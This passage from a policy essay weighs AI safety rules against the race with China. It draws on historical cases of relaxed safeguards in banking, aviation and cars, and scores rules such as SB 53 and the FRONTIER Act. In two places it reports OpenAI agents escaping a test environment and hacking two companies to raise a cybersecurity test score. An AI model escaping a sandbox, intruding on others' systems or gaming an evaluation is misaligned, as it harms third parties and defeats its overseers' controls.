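The comparison with export controls is much closer for deliberate misuse. Suppose a law requires developers to make their models refuse to help with cyberattacks. A criminal who gets a refusal can try a Chinese model instead. If that model has open weights, anyone can copy it, so supply is not a constraint and the rule's value depends mainly on whether the foreign model is as good. A rule on the most dangerous abilities may be worth keeping while American models are months ahead, since it gives defenders time, but a rule against help that many free models already give would achieve less.

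Requiring AI models to refuse harmful requests would probably still achieve something, even if people could get models without that restriction. The National Research Council found that encryption spread slowly even though people could download it for free, because most people used whatever came with their ordinary software. Similarly, some criminals are lazy or unskilled and may give up after a refusal. A hostile government would not give up, just as the major powers of the 1990s didn't need American encryption.

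Rules on protecting model weights help stop thieves from copying a model, which does less good once they can download an equally strong one. But keeping intruders out of a developer's computers also prevents them from tampering with the models its customers use, and that protection remains valuable when foreign models catch up.

A safety rule can also fail if it drives customers to less safe foreign products. Whether it does depends on how much trouble it causes them. The satellite controls drove buyers to European manufacturers because buying there avoided long waits and uncertain approvals. An AI rule that required a government license for each foreign customer could have the same effect. SB 53 doesn't delay sales, so a foreign customer would gain no time by switching to a Chinese model.

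## Past cases in which safeguards were relaxed and harm followed

Governments have also relaxed rules that were still preventing harm. The United States has well-documented examples in savings and loans, banking, aircraft and cars, and Britain had a similar experience in banking. The pressure from competitors or new technology was real each time. People still dispute how much of the later harm came from relaxing the rules.

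### Savings and loans

Savings and loan associations (S&Ls) lent savers' deposits to home buyers, usually at a rate fixed for 20 to 30 years. Federal rules capped the interest they could pay savers. The caps kept S&Ls' costs down until money-market funds, which first appeared in 1972, offered small savers the higher rates that large investors got. The funds grew from $3.3 billion at the end of 1977 to $236.3 billion five years later, according to White's *The Savings and Loan Debacle*. S&Ls couldn't simply pay savers more, because their income came from old mortgages at low rates.

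Congress responded with two laws, in 1980 and 1982. President Reagan called the second "a long-term solution for troubled thrift institutions" (thrifts are savings and loans and similar savings banks). At the signing, he said, "All in all, I think we hit the jackpot" (Reagan Library, 1982).

White, a former S&L regulator, thinks it was sensible to lift the caps and let S&Ls make more kinds of loans, but a mistake to weaken safety rules at the same time, when owners in financial trouble had the most reason to gamble. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, takes much the same view. The table separates the changes into these two groups.

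| Change in the early 1980s | Reason for it | Sound? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of caps on deposit interest | Savers were moving to money-market funds | Yes |
| Adjustable-rate mortgages | S&Ls' income could rise with interest rates | Yes |
| More consumer and business lending | S&Ls depended too heavily on home loans | Yes, with close supervision |
| Deposit insurance of $100,000 per account, up from $40,000 | Savers would have less reason to leave | Disputed |
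| Required capital of 3 percent of insured deposits, down from 5 | Weak S&Ls could stay open until interest rates fell | No |
| Accounting rules that hid losses | The government could avoid paying to close S&Ls | No |
| Loans for the full appraised value of a building project | S&Ls could earn more from property | No |
| Fewer examiners | The administration wanted a smaller government | No |

Capital matters because owners with little of their own money at stake can profit from bad bets. Suppose an owner puts $2 million into an S&L, which makes loans that are equally likely to gain or lose $20 million. If the loans do well, the owner gains $20 million. If they fail, the owner loses $2 million and the deposit insurer pays the other $18 million. The actual rules allowed a new S&L with $2 million in capital to have $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year, so a loss of less than 0.2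 percent of those assets would wipe out the owners' stake.

States also competed to be lenient. Many of California's largest S&Ls switched from state to federal charters, and the assets of its state-chartered S&Ls fell from $82 billion in 1980 to less than $30 billion in 1982. California then let its S&Ls invest in real estate without limit. Its supervisory staff shrank from 178 in 1978 to 44 in 1983.

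The savings and loan (S&L) industry's assets grew by 56 percent in three years. Empire Savings of Texas grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, then failed in March 1984. From 1986 to 1995, federal agencies closed or otherwise disposed of 1,043 S&Ls. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion.

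England (1992), in *Lessons from the Savings and Loan Debacle*, blames the savings and loan (S&L) crisis on the older regulations and federal deposit insurance. By 1980, before Congress began deregulating, the industry owed $110 billion more than its assets were worth. That figure must value the old mortgages at market prices, because S&Ls' own books still showed $32 billion in capital. Deposit insurance then let failing S&Ls keep attracting money, since savers had no reason to care whether an S&L was sound. White also blames bad luck. Oil prices fell sharply in 1986, ruining many property projects in the Southwest, and Congress withdrew tax breaks for commercial property the same year.

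Most of the final cost still seems to have been avoidable. A national commission estimated that closing the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly a sixth of the eventual total. Mutual savings banks had run into similar trouble when interest rates rose, but their insurer, the FDIC, had the money to close failing banks and kept the others under tight control. It lost far less on the savings banks than was lost on the S&Ls. This favorable account is the FDIC's own, but interest rates and old regulations affected both groups, so they don't easily explain the difference in cost.

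### Finance before 2008

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which trade securities and help companies issue them. Regulators gradually allowed more exceptions. In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with the insurer Travelers, which put pressure on Congress to change the law, because otherwise the merged company would have had to sell many of Travelers' businesses.

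Congress relaxed safeguards on banks in 1999 with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which let them combine with securities firms and insurers. Supporters said that the combined companies would be safer, more profitable and better able to compete with large foreign banks, which already sold loans, securities and insurance together. Opponents warned of speculation and another crash like the one in 1929. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Deregulation Redux*, a chapter of the official American report on the 2008 crisis, describes both sides.

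There is a strong argument that the repeal of Glass-Steagall mattered little. The 1999 law ended only two of the act's four main restrictions. It kept the general bans on banks dealing in securities and on investment banks taking deposits, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Myth of Financial Market Deregulation* notes. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, two of the best-known failures, were investment banks that had never merged with a large commercial bank. Glass-Steagall had never stopped banks from making mortgage loans and selling them to other companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act*. Canada let its banks own investment banks from 1987, and none of its large banks failed in 2008. The repeal may even have helped in the crisis by making it easier for JPMorgan to buy Bear Stearns and Bank of America to buy Merrill Lynch.

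Citigroup needed a huge rescue during the financial crisis, and its former co-chief executive John Reed later said that keeping commercial and investment banking separate would have made a catastrophic failure less likely. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the 1999 law ending that separation made it hard for any one regulator to see all the risks inside a large bank. The repeal probably made some companies harder to supervise, but the commission didn't include it among its main conclusions about the causes of the crisis.

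Even a critic of deregulation writing for New Economic Perspectives (2011) says that the 1999 repeal of the Glass-Steagall Act "had little practical effect", because regulators had already gutted the act through exceptions and weak enforcement. If so, the 1999 vote is the wrong event to blame, but officials had still relaxed the rule over many years, through decisions that few people noticed.

The evidence against the next relaxation is stronger. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. "Over-the-counter" derivatives are private deals made outside an exchange. In 1998 Brooksley Born, head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed that her agency supervise them. Other regulators and the industry objected that this could drive an $80 trillion business to unregulated places overseas, according to American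 Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*. (The $80 trillion was the total used to calculate payments, which were far smaller.)

In November 1999, after Born had left office, the Treasury secretary and the heads of three agencies recommended exempting most of these contracts. Their report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), warned that legal uncertainty could damage American leadership "by driving transactions off-shore". The Securities and Exchange Commission also used a version of the argument from fast technical change. It testified to Congress that the market's "rapid evolution" required rules that gave companies more legal certainty and promoted new products (SEC).

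Congress granted the exemption in December 2000 and also barred the states from regulating the contracts. It set almost no federal requirements in place of state rules, much as the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have done. The working group had said that it would keep monitoring the market and that some regulation might become necessary, but Congress didn't pass any until 2010.

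The insurer American International Group (AIG) collapsed in 2008. Its London unit had sold credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a borrower defaults, on securities backed by risky mortgages. The swaps resembled insurance, but the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 kept state insurance regulators from supervising them, according to Insurance Journal (2011). AIG didn't have to set money aside for claims, and when house prices fell it couldn't pay. The government committed about $182 billion to the company, which it later recovered. Warnings that regulation would push swap trading offshore had overlooked the danger that losses abroad could still threaten the American economy, as those of AIG's London unit did.

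The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Born (2013) was a member of the commission, so she helped judge a law that had defeated her own proposal. The commission also found that regulators had plenty of power they didn't use. For example, the Federal Reserve could have set mortgage lending standards but didn't. Two other federal agencies prevented states from acting against abusive lenders.

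Four of the commission's ten members dissented. Three of them noted that banks had also failed in European countries with different rules, which suggests that American deregulation doesn't fully explain the crisis. Most over-the-counter derivatives played little part in it. In 1998, 98 percent of them concerned interest rates or currencies. Nobody knows whether Born's agency would have made AIG hold reserves, but the 2000 law made it hard for any American regulator to try.

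American politicians continued to cite foreign competition until the crisis began. In January 2007 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Sen. Charles Schumer published a report, prepared with the consultancy McKinsey, warning that New York could lose its place as the world's financial capital within ten years. They recommended enforcing some accounting rules less strictly, limiting lawsuits, and making sure the new international bank rules didn't require American banks to hold more capital than foreign ones. They also recommended Britain's approach to regulation as a model, shortly before that approach failed. The mortgage market began to fail within months of the report's publication, so the report can't have done much to cause the crisis.

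In 2005 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, promised businesses "not just a light touch but a limited touch" in regulation. The law also required Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, to consider the country's competitive position. In September 2007 the mortgage lender Northern Rock suffered the first run on a British bank since 1866. The next year the government began a rescue of the Royal Bank of Scotland that eventually took £45.5 billion of public money.

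The regulator's new chairman, Adair Turner, published a review of the failure in March 2009. The Turner Review said that supervisors had trusted markets to correct themselves and managers to control their own risks. Supervisors had checked whether banks had proper procedures but paid less attention to whether the banks' business plans were safe. Turner told a parliamentary committee that before the crisis, politicians had pressed the regulator to be less intrusive. His review called for much more capital and closer supervision. It also blamed global flows of cheap money and faulty mathematical models of risk, which British regulators could not have fixed alone.

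### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new plane, but within weeks it decided instead to put new engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s.

The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

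The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. A rule it adopted in 2005 let companies choose and manage those employees themselves, under FAA supervision. The official reasons were mostly practical. The agency couldn't match the companies' expertise, and its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Aerospace companies also cited foreign competition, saying that slow certification held back American exports. President Trump signed a law encouraging more delegation on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash.

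The House Transportation Committee published its investigation in September 2020. It blamed Boeing's mistaken engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Among its findings:

- Competition with the A320neo put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule.
- Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator, so it had a strong reason to play down MCAS.
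- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four.
- In a 2016 survey, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who did certification work and answered the survey said they had experienced undue pressure.
- After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the unrepaired fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

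Delegation is not the only plausible cause. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and worth keeping. American airlines had become very safe while it was in use. Indonesian investigators also blamed poor maintenance and the crew's response. Even a large government staff might have missed a danger that Boeing didn't fully disclose. The FAA didn't know how powerful MCAS had become, partly because Boeing had strengthened it late in the design.

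Still, delegation left the FAA dependent on the company for information. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but reversed part of the earlier trend. The FAA must now approve each employee who does work on its behalf. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the law protects employees who report problems.

The 737 MAX also failed as a response to Airbus. Regulators grounded it worldwide for 20 months or more, which cost Boeing about $20 billion. In 2018 Boeing delivered slightly more airliners than Airbus (806 against 800), but in 2019 Airbus delivered 863 and Boeing 380. Foreign regulators had usually trusted the FAA's judgment of American planes, which gave Boeing an advantage in every foreign market. After the crashes, the FAA lost that trust, and European regulators insisted on their own review of the MAX.

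### Cars and the Reagan package

By 1980 Japanese companies had about a fifth of the American car market, and American carmakers lost about $4 billion that year. On April 6, 1981, the Reagan administration responded with "Actions to Help the U.S. Auto Industry", a package that proposed to cancel, delay or relax 34 environmental and safety rules.

The most important of these rules required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. In 1977, the government estimated that the rule would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The administration first delayed it, then canceled it in October 1981. Officials said the rule might save few lives because carmakers planned to use automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and drivers could easily detach these belts.

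Insurance companies sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the government in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. All nine justices agreed that officials had acted arbitrarily because they hadn't considered simply requiring airbags. If one way of complying with a rule doesn't work, the government needs to explain why it shouldn't require another. The court said the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

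The government adopted a new rule in 1984, but it covered all new cars only from the 1990 model year, six years later than the original rule would have. Nobody can say how many people died because of the delay, since most cars under the original rule would have had belts that people could detach. Airbags also saved fewer lives than officials had predicted, about 2,800 in 2017 by the government's estimate, partly because far more people were wearing seat belts by then. Early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed more than 290 people, many of them children. But the government estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017.

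The foreign competition argument was weak in this case because the rules also applied to Japanese cars sold in the United States, so relaxing them saved money for Toyota and Honda too. A defender could reply that the rules hurt American companies more because they were short of cash and had to redesign most of their cars at once. That was a reason for temporary financial help or a later deadline. The administration also used a more direct remedy, an agreement in May 1981 that Japan would limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. This helped the American companies but made cars more expensive for buyers.

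American carmakers had made stronger claims a decade earlier. The Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered them to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90 percent by 1975. Lee Iacocca, a senior executive at Ford, warned that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles". In late 1972, Honda cars with a new engine met the 1975 limits at the Environmental Protection Agency's laboratory without a catalytic converter. When the head of General Motors suggested that the design would work only on small engines, Honda adapted a large Chevrolet V8, which also met the limits.

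Honda's engine proved that the American companies were wrong to say nobody could meet the 1975 standard. It didn't prove that every limit was practical, since it missed the much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides planned for 1976, and the government postponed several deadlines during the 1970s. Legislators who hear that an AI safeguard is technically impossible can check whether any other developer, including a foreign one, already uses it.

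### Why these cases can't show how often relaxation causes harm

Historians and official inquiries study disasters, but hardly anyone writes about it when a government relaxes a rule and nothing happens. Suppose governments relax 100 safety rules and ten of the changes end badly, a failure rate of 10 percent. If historians write about nine of those ten and only two of the other 90, a reader will see nine disasters in 11 cases and conclude that relaxation fails 82 percent of the time.

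Some relaxations seem to have been harmless. Reagan's 1981 package led to a weaker rule on bumpers, which from 1982 had to withstand crashes at 2.5 miles an hour instead of 5. The government's own evaluation in 1987 found no loss of safety and no overall change in costs for car owners. Aviation offers a stronger example. Since 1953 US rules had generally required airliners with two engines to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, in case one engine failed. Jet engines became far more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes, and later much longer, for airlines that met strict standards for engines and maintenance. Twin-engine jets now cross oceans every day with an excellent safety record. Technical change had made the old rule too strict, and the FAA replaced it with conditions that addressed the same danger.

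A relaxation can also look harmless for years. Eight years passed between the derivatives law and AIG's collapse, and 13 between the FAA's delegation rule and the first MAX crash. Someone counting successful relaxations in 2006 would have included both. Such counts can be biased in either direction, because nobody can name the people a rule saved or those who died waiting for a product it delayed.

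It isn't always clear what counts as relaxing a rule. *Regulation and Deregulation*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*, uses money-market funds to show how hard it is to separate deregulation from changes in the market. When savers moved their money to the funds, the caps on deposit interest covered less of the market, even though the law hadn't changed. Born likewise blames the 2008 crisis partly on a failure to regulate new markets, which didn't involve repealing a law.

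Including countries that had no disaster reduces the selection problem. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache did this in *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility* (1998), which studied banking in 53 countries from 1980 to 1995. They found that banking crises were more likely in countries that had freed interest rates from government control. The added risk was smaller where the rule of law was strong, corruption was low and courts enforced contracts well. The S&L crisis only partly fits this pattern, because the United States had strong courts but weak supervision of S&Ls.

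## When the reasoning holds: a test applied to actual rules

Legislators can't learn from past cases how often relaxing a rule goes wrong, so they need to judge each AI rule separately. Six questions cover most of what has mattered in the evidence from AI and other industries.

### Six questions about a rule

1. Does the rule cost enough time to matter? A yes favors relaxing it. Developers could settle this by showing an auditor when each model was ready and what then held it up. Legislators could compare that delay with the size of the lead.
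2. Does keeping the rule still prevent the harm if rivals ignore it? A no favors relaxing it. Testers can check whether foreign models already give the help that the rule forbids, and whether the required safeguard still works on the newest models.
3. Does the harm fall at home whoever wins? A no favors relaxing the rule, because winning would then protect the country too. Incident reports are the best evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The American lead over China did nothing to protect either company.
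4. Would a rival match the rule? A no favors relaxing it. Foreign laws are some evidence, but a rival's response to a real offer would be better.
5. Would revising the rule, or another policy, do as well? A no favors relaxing it. To find out, legislators need a rival draft that gives the same protection with less delay, or an estimate of how much time chip controls or extra reviewers would win back.
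6. Can the government undo the relaxation if it proves wrong? A yes favors relaxing the rule. The evidence is who has the power to restore it, how long that would take, and whether the damage would come sooner.

Some answers matter more than others, so legislators shouldn't simply tally them. If a rule barely delays developers, foreign competition is no reason to relax it, whatever the other answers are. If revising the rule would work as well as relaxing it, legislators should revise it. The remaining answers matter most when a rule causes long delays and has no better version.

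### Five rules and one ban

The table gives the answers for five rules. The last row covers a ban on state AI laws, which is itself a relaxation, so its answers are for the state laws on frontier developers that the ban would remove.

| Measure | Costs enough time to matter? | Works if rivals ignore it? | Harm at home whoever wins? | Would China match it? | Would something else do as well? | Can relaxing be undone? | Result |
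| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety policies and incident reports (SB 53) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | A national version | Yes, but missing reports stay missing | Keep |
| Independent audits (FRONTIER Act) | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not fully | Slowly | Adopt, with changes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Probably not | Mostly | Yes | The duties already bind Chinese sellers | Clearer guidance would help | Slowly | Keep and simplify |
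| Approval before release | Yes | Only for abilities that foreign models lack | Yes | It reviews chatbots, mostly for political content | Often | Yes | Use only for the most dangerous models |
| Unilateral pacing rule | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unknown | A joint limit would be better | Perhaps too late | Depends on the lead |
| Ban on state AI laws | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | A federal standard | Only with an expiry date or a new law | Reject unless federal rules replace the state ones |

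SB 53 is the easiest case. It delays developers by days at most, and only they can report what their unreleased models have done. If California repealed the law and restored it a year later, it couldn't recover any reports that developers hadn't written in the meantime.

Audits would take more staff time, but the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published doesn't require developers to delay a release until an audit is done. The largest developers would need an assessment at least every six months, covering the models they use internally as well as those they sell. This requirement would start a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client, which allows for the shortage of qualified people. The government would also have to revoke a verifier's license if new technology made its methods obsolete, so the audits should stay useful longer than a fixed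 list of tests.

The industry objects to sharing data and to the bill's audits, which a critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* calls an "aggressive auditing regime." Giving more people access to a developer's secrets could lead to more leaks to China, which might reduce the lead more than the paperwork does. But the bill lets developers restrict copying and require auditors to work on their premises. A worse flaw is that officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

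The bill also addresses the objection that dangerous help is available elsewhere. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, unless the only other source is another AI model of this kind. A developer therefore couldn't claim that exception just because a Chinese model provides similar information.

The evidence on the EU's duties is thinner. Brookings cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act costs €400,000 per company and a projection that the act will cut AI investment in Europe by 20 percent over five years. The compliance cost is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer in California. The drop in investment would be serious, but the projection covers the whole act, not just the duties for general-purpose models. Brookings also notes that private AI investment was €62.5 billion in the United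 States and €9 billion in the EU and Britain combined. That gap predates the duties for general-purpose models, so they can't have caused it, although some investors may have expected them.

Requiring approval before release can delay a model considerably. aicentral's *Free to Build* says an early draft of President Trump's June order reportedly included 90-day reviews. If the American lead were three months, a 90-day wait would bring a model to market at about the same time as its Chinese equivalent. The developer would still be ahead in its own research, but unreleased models can also do harm, as OpenAI's agents did. A government that wants approvals should therefore limit them to a few dangerous abilities, set deadlines for reviewers, and use audits to cover what happens before release.

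A ban on state laws saves developers little time and may remove the only binding rules they face. The federal draft of June 2026 could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But it does much better on the test than the ten-year moratorium of 2025, because it includes federal audits and a three-year limit. Supporters of preemption have a fair argument for writing a federal standard soon. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the states keep passing different laws.

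These rules cause delays ranging from a few days to more than a year, so no single answer about AI regulation and competition with China applies to all of them.

### One pacing rule with a short lead and a long one

Suppose Congress ordered American developers to stop improving their models for six months and use the time for safety research, while Chinese developers kept improving theirs. Whether that is wise depends on the raw lead and on how much Chinese developers rely on copying.

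If foreign developers copy nothing, they keep progressing at the same speed and gain a full six months. If copying supplies 80 percent of their progress, as in Gan's central example, the catch-up time is about twice the raw lead. The table shows where American developers would stand at the end of the halt.

| Raw lead before the halt | If China copies nothing | If copying supplies 80% of China's progress |
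| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3 months behind | Level |
| 6 months | Level | 2 months ahead |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 7 months ahead |

If the U.S. lead is three months, the rule fails the test. At best the lead is gone when the halt ends, and at worst China is three months ahead and may stay ahead. Congress could still order a halt of a month or two, or one that ends early if China refuses to match it.

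With a 12-month lead, American developers stay well ahead on either assumption. The rule also prevents more of the harm, because the rival is further from building the dangerous models itself. Congress should then be willing to adopt the halt if the danger is serious and developers are required to spend the time on safety.

The verdict on a six-month halt changes at a lead of between three and six months. Current estimates put the American lead at four to ten months, so people can reasonably disagree about such a halt. Better evidence about copying would help them more than another ranking of models. For SB 53, the answer is the same at every lead tested, because a delay of a few days hardly changes even a three-month lead.

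### The best case for a lighter touch

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doesn't oppose all AI law. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, provided it replaces the "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" patchwork of state rules. After the November elections, Londono (2026) saw a chance for compromise in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but Trump could veto it, so a light law that deals with the main concerns has the best chance of passing.

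The argument is strongest when it concerns mistakes that nobody sees. If a rule delays a cure, the patients who die waiting never learn that the rule was to blame. Officials who regulate after every alarming new model may also accumulate rules that nobody designed as a whole. In the Washington Examiner, Londono says that an administration that panics at each advance doesn't have much of a policy, and warns against rigid rules before people understand a technology's benefits. Brookings, which worries about the burden on start-ups, also supports giving more visas to foreign researchers to help the United States compete.

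This is a good argument against broad approval rules and long unilateral halts, which impose large burdens based on uncertain forecasts. It is much weaker against SB 53, which exempts start-ups from its heavier duties and supplies the information a cautious legislator would want. Brookings also relies on existing statutes and on cooperation among developers, such as their Frontier Model Forum. But laws against hacking apply after a break-in, and neither voluntary cooperation nor SB 53, which was already in force, prevented the one at Hugging Face. SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards, so preventing such accidents requires more than disclosure.

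### The best case for stricter rules

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki signed, and both companies endorsed the letter.

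The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control. Society may then need to slow AI development to gain time. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. The signatories therefore ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

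This accepts much of the fear about foreign rivals but reaches a different conclusion. If no country can safely slow down alone, governments need a way to do it together, and dropping domestic rules doesn't provide one. Many signatories also have inside knowledge of the systems and could lose money if development slowed. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Dawn Song of Meta called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need, but said nobody could invent it safely during a crisis. Their comments are among 70 that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*.

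The signatories disagree about what should happen next. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding oversight immediately. Dylan Moore of OpenAI says the United States should keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advance. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, worries that many plans for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands. Outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter is too mild. He argues that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

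Most people in the industry did not sign the letter. By one count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. Some of the letter's claims are also better supported than others. The Institute for Progress found good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous the result would be. Anthropic's own tests suggested faster progress since Mythos, while Epoch AI's showed no speed-up as of August.

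The Institute for Progress still recommends preparing, and suggests "if-then" pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are too risky. If companies then did such research, the government would encourage them to move computing power and staff from it to safety research or to new uses of existing models. Legislators can support this preparation, along with disclosure and audits, without deciding now that American developers should slow down even if foreign developers do not.

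### Who should have to prove what

People often disagree about a rule because each side expects the other to prove its case. Thierer, a critic of heavy technology regulation, contrasts Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" one in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. Trying first works well for most products because the harm is limited and the seller can learn from it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that this changes when a company might kill everyone by mistake. He wants developers to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear plants and airliners, and to get a neutral third party's approval before proceeding.

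The FRONTIER Act splits the burden of proof between developers and the government. The largest developers would have to satisfy a verifier that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. But the government could suspend a model only after finding an imminent danger, and it would have to put its reasons in writing before making the suspension final.

Whoever holds the evidence should generally have to produce it. A developer that says a law delays its models can show the dates, just as American exporters had to show that foreigners sold comparable products. Officials who say China is about to overtake the United States can show their intelligence to congressional committees, even if the public can't see it. People who want approval or pacing rules should have to show why lighter rules aren't enough, since the burdens of strict rules are certain. But they can't do this if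 companies keep the relevant evidence secret, so anyone who wants to repeal a disclosure rule should have to justify the repeal first.

### Two losses that may be permanent

Supporters of strict rules warn that a catastrophe can't be undone, and their opponents say the same about losing the lead to China. Neither warning settles the matter, because American developers could regain some kinds of lead and a disaster can be terrible without ending civilization. The decision depends on how likely each loss is and how bad it would be. If a rule removes a 2 percent chance of catastrophe but adds a 1 percent chance of permanent defeat, it is worth having unless defeat would be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe.

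Even people who want to slow AI down accept far more risk than other industries do. The AI Futures Project gives an example limit of about a 1 percent risk per company per month, on average, that humanity permanently loses control to AI. It contrasts this with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The group doesn't think 1 percent is safe, but chose it as a limit the United States might meet while staying ahead of China.

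Waiting can be irreversible too. A government may plan to slow AI development once AI can automate software engineering, but the AI Futures Project points out that officials could change their minds, or not agree that AI had reached that point until it had become even more dangerous. But Carlsmith warns that a badly designed slowdown could cause a political backlash, or let unused progress build up and then arrive all at once. So it is reasonable to keep the rules that impose little burden, and to prepare the more burdensome ones before deciding whether to use them.

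People who agree on all the probabilities may still disagree about what to do. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country that rushes to build superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of causing human extinction, and its rival would have a 60 percent chance. If both go slowly, the chance is 10 percent, and the resulting world is somewhere between what each side wants.

Suppose two senators accept these figures and know that the rival will go slowly if their country does. Both count extinction as 0 and a world led by their own country as 1. Suppose also that going slowly leads to a world valued halfway between one led by their country and one led by the rival. The first senator values a world led by the rival at 0.5. Going slowly is then worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, against 0.5 for rushing, so this senator votes to go slowly. The second thinks a world led by the rival would be as bad as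 extinction. For this senator, going slowly is worth only 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so rushing is better. The senators disagree about how bad it would be to live in a world that China led, so more accurate tests of Chinese models wouldn't bring them closer to agreement.
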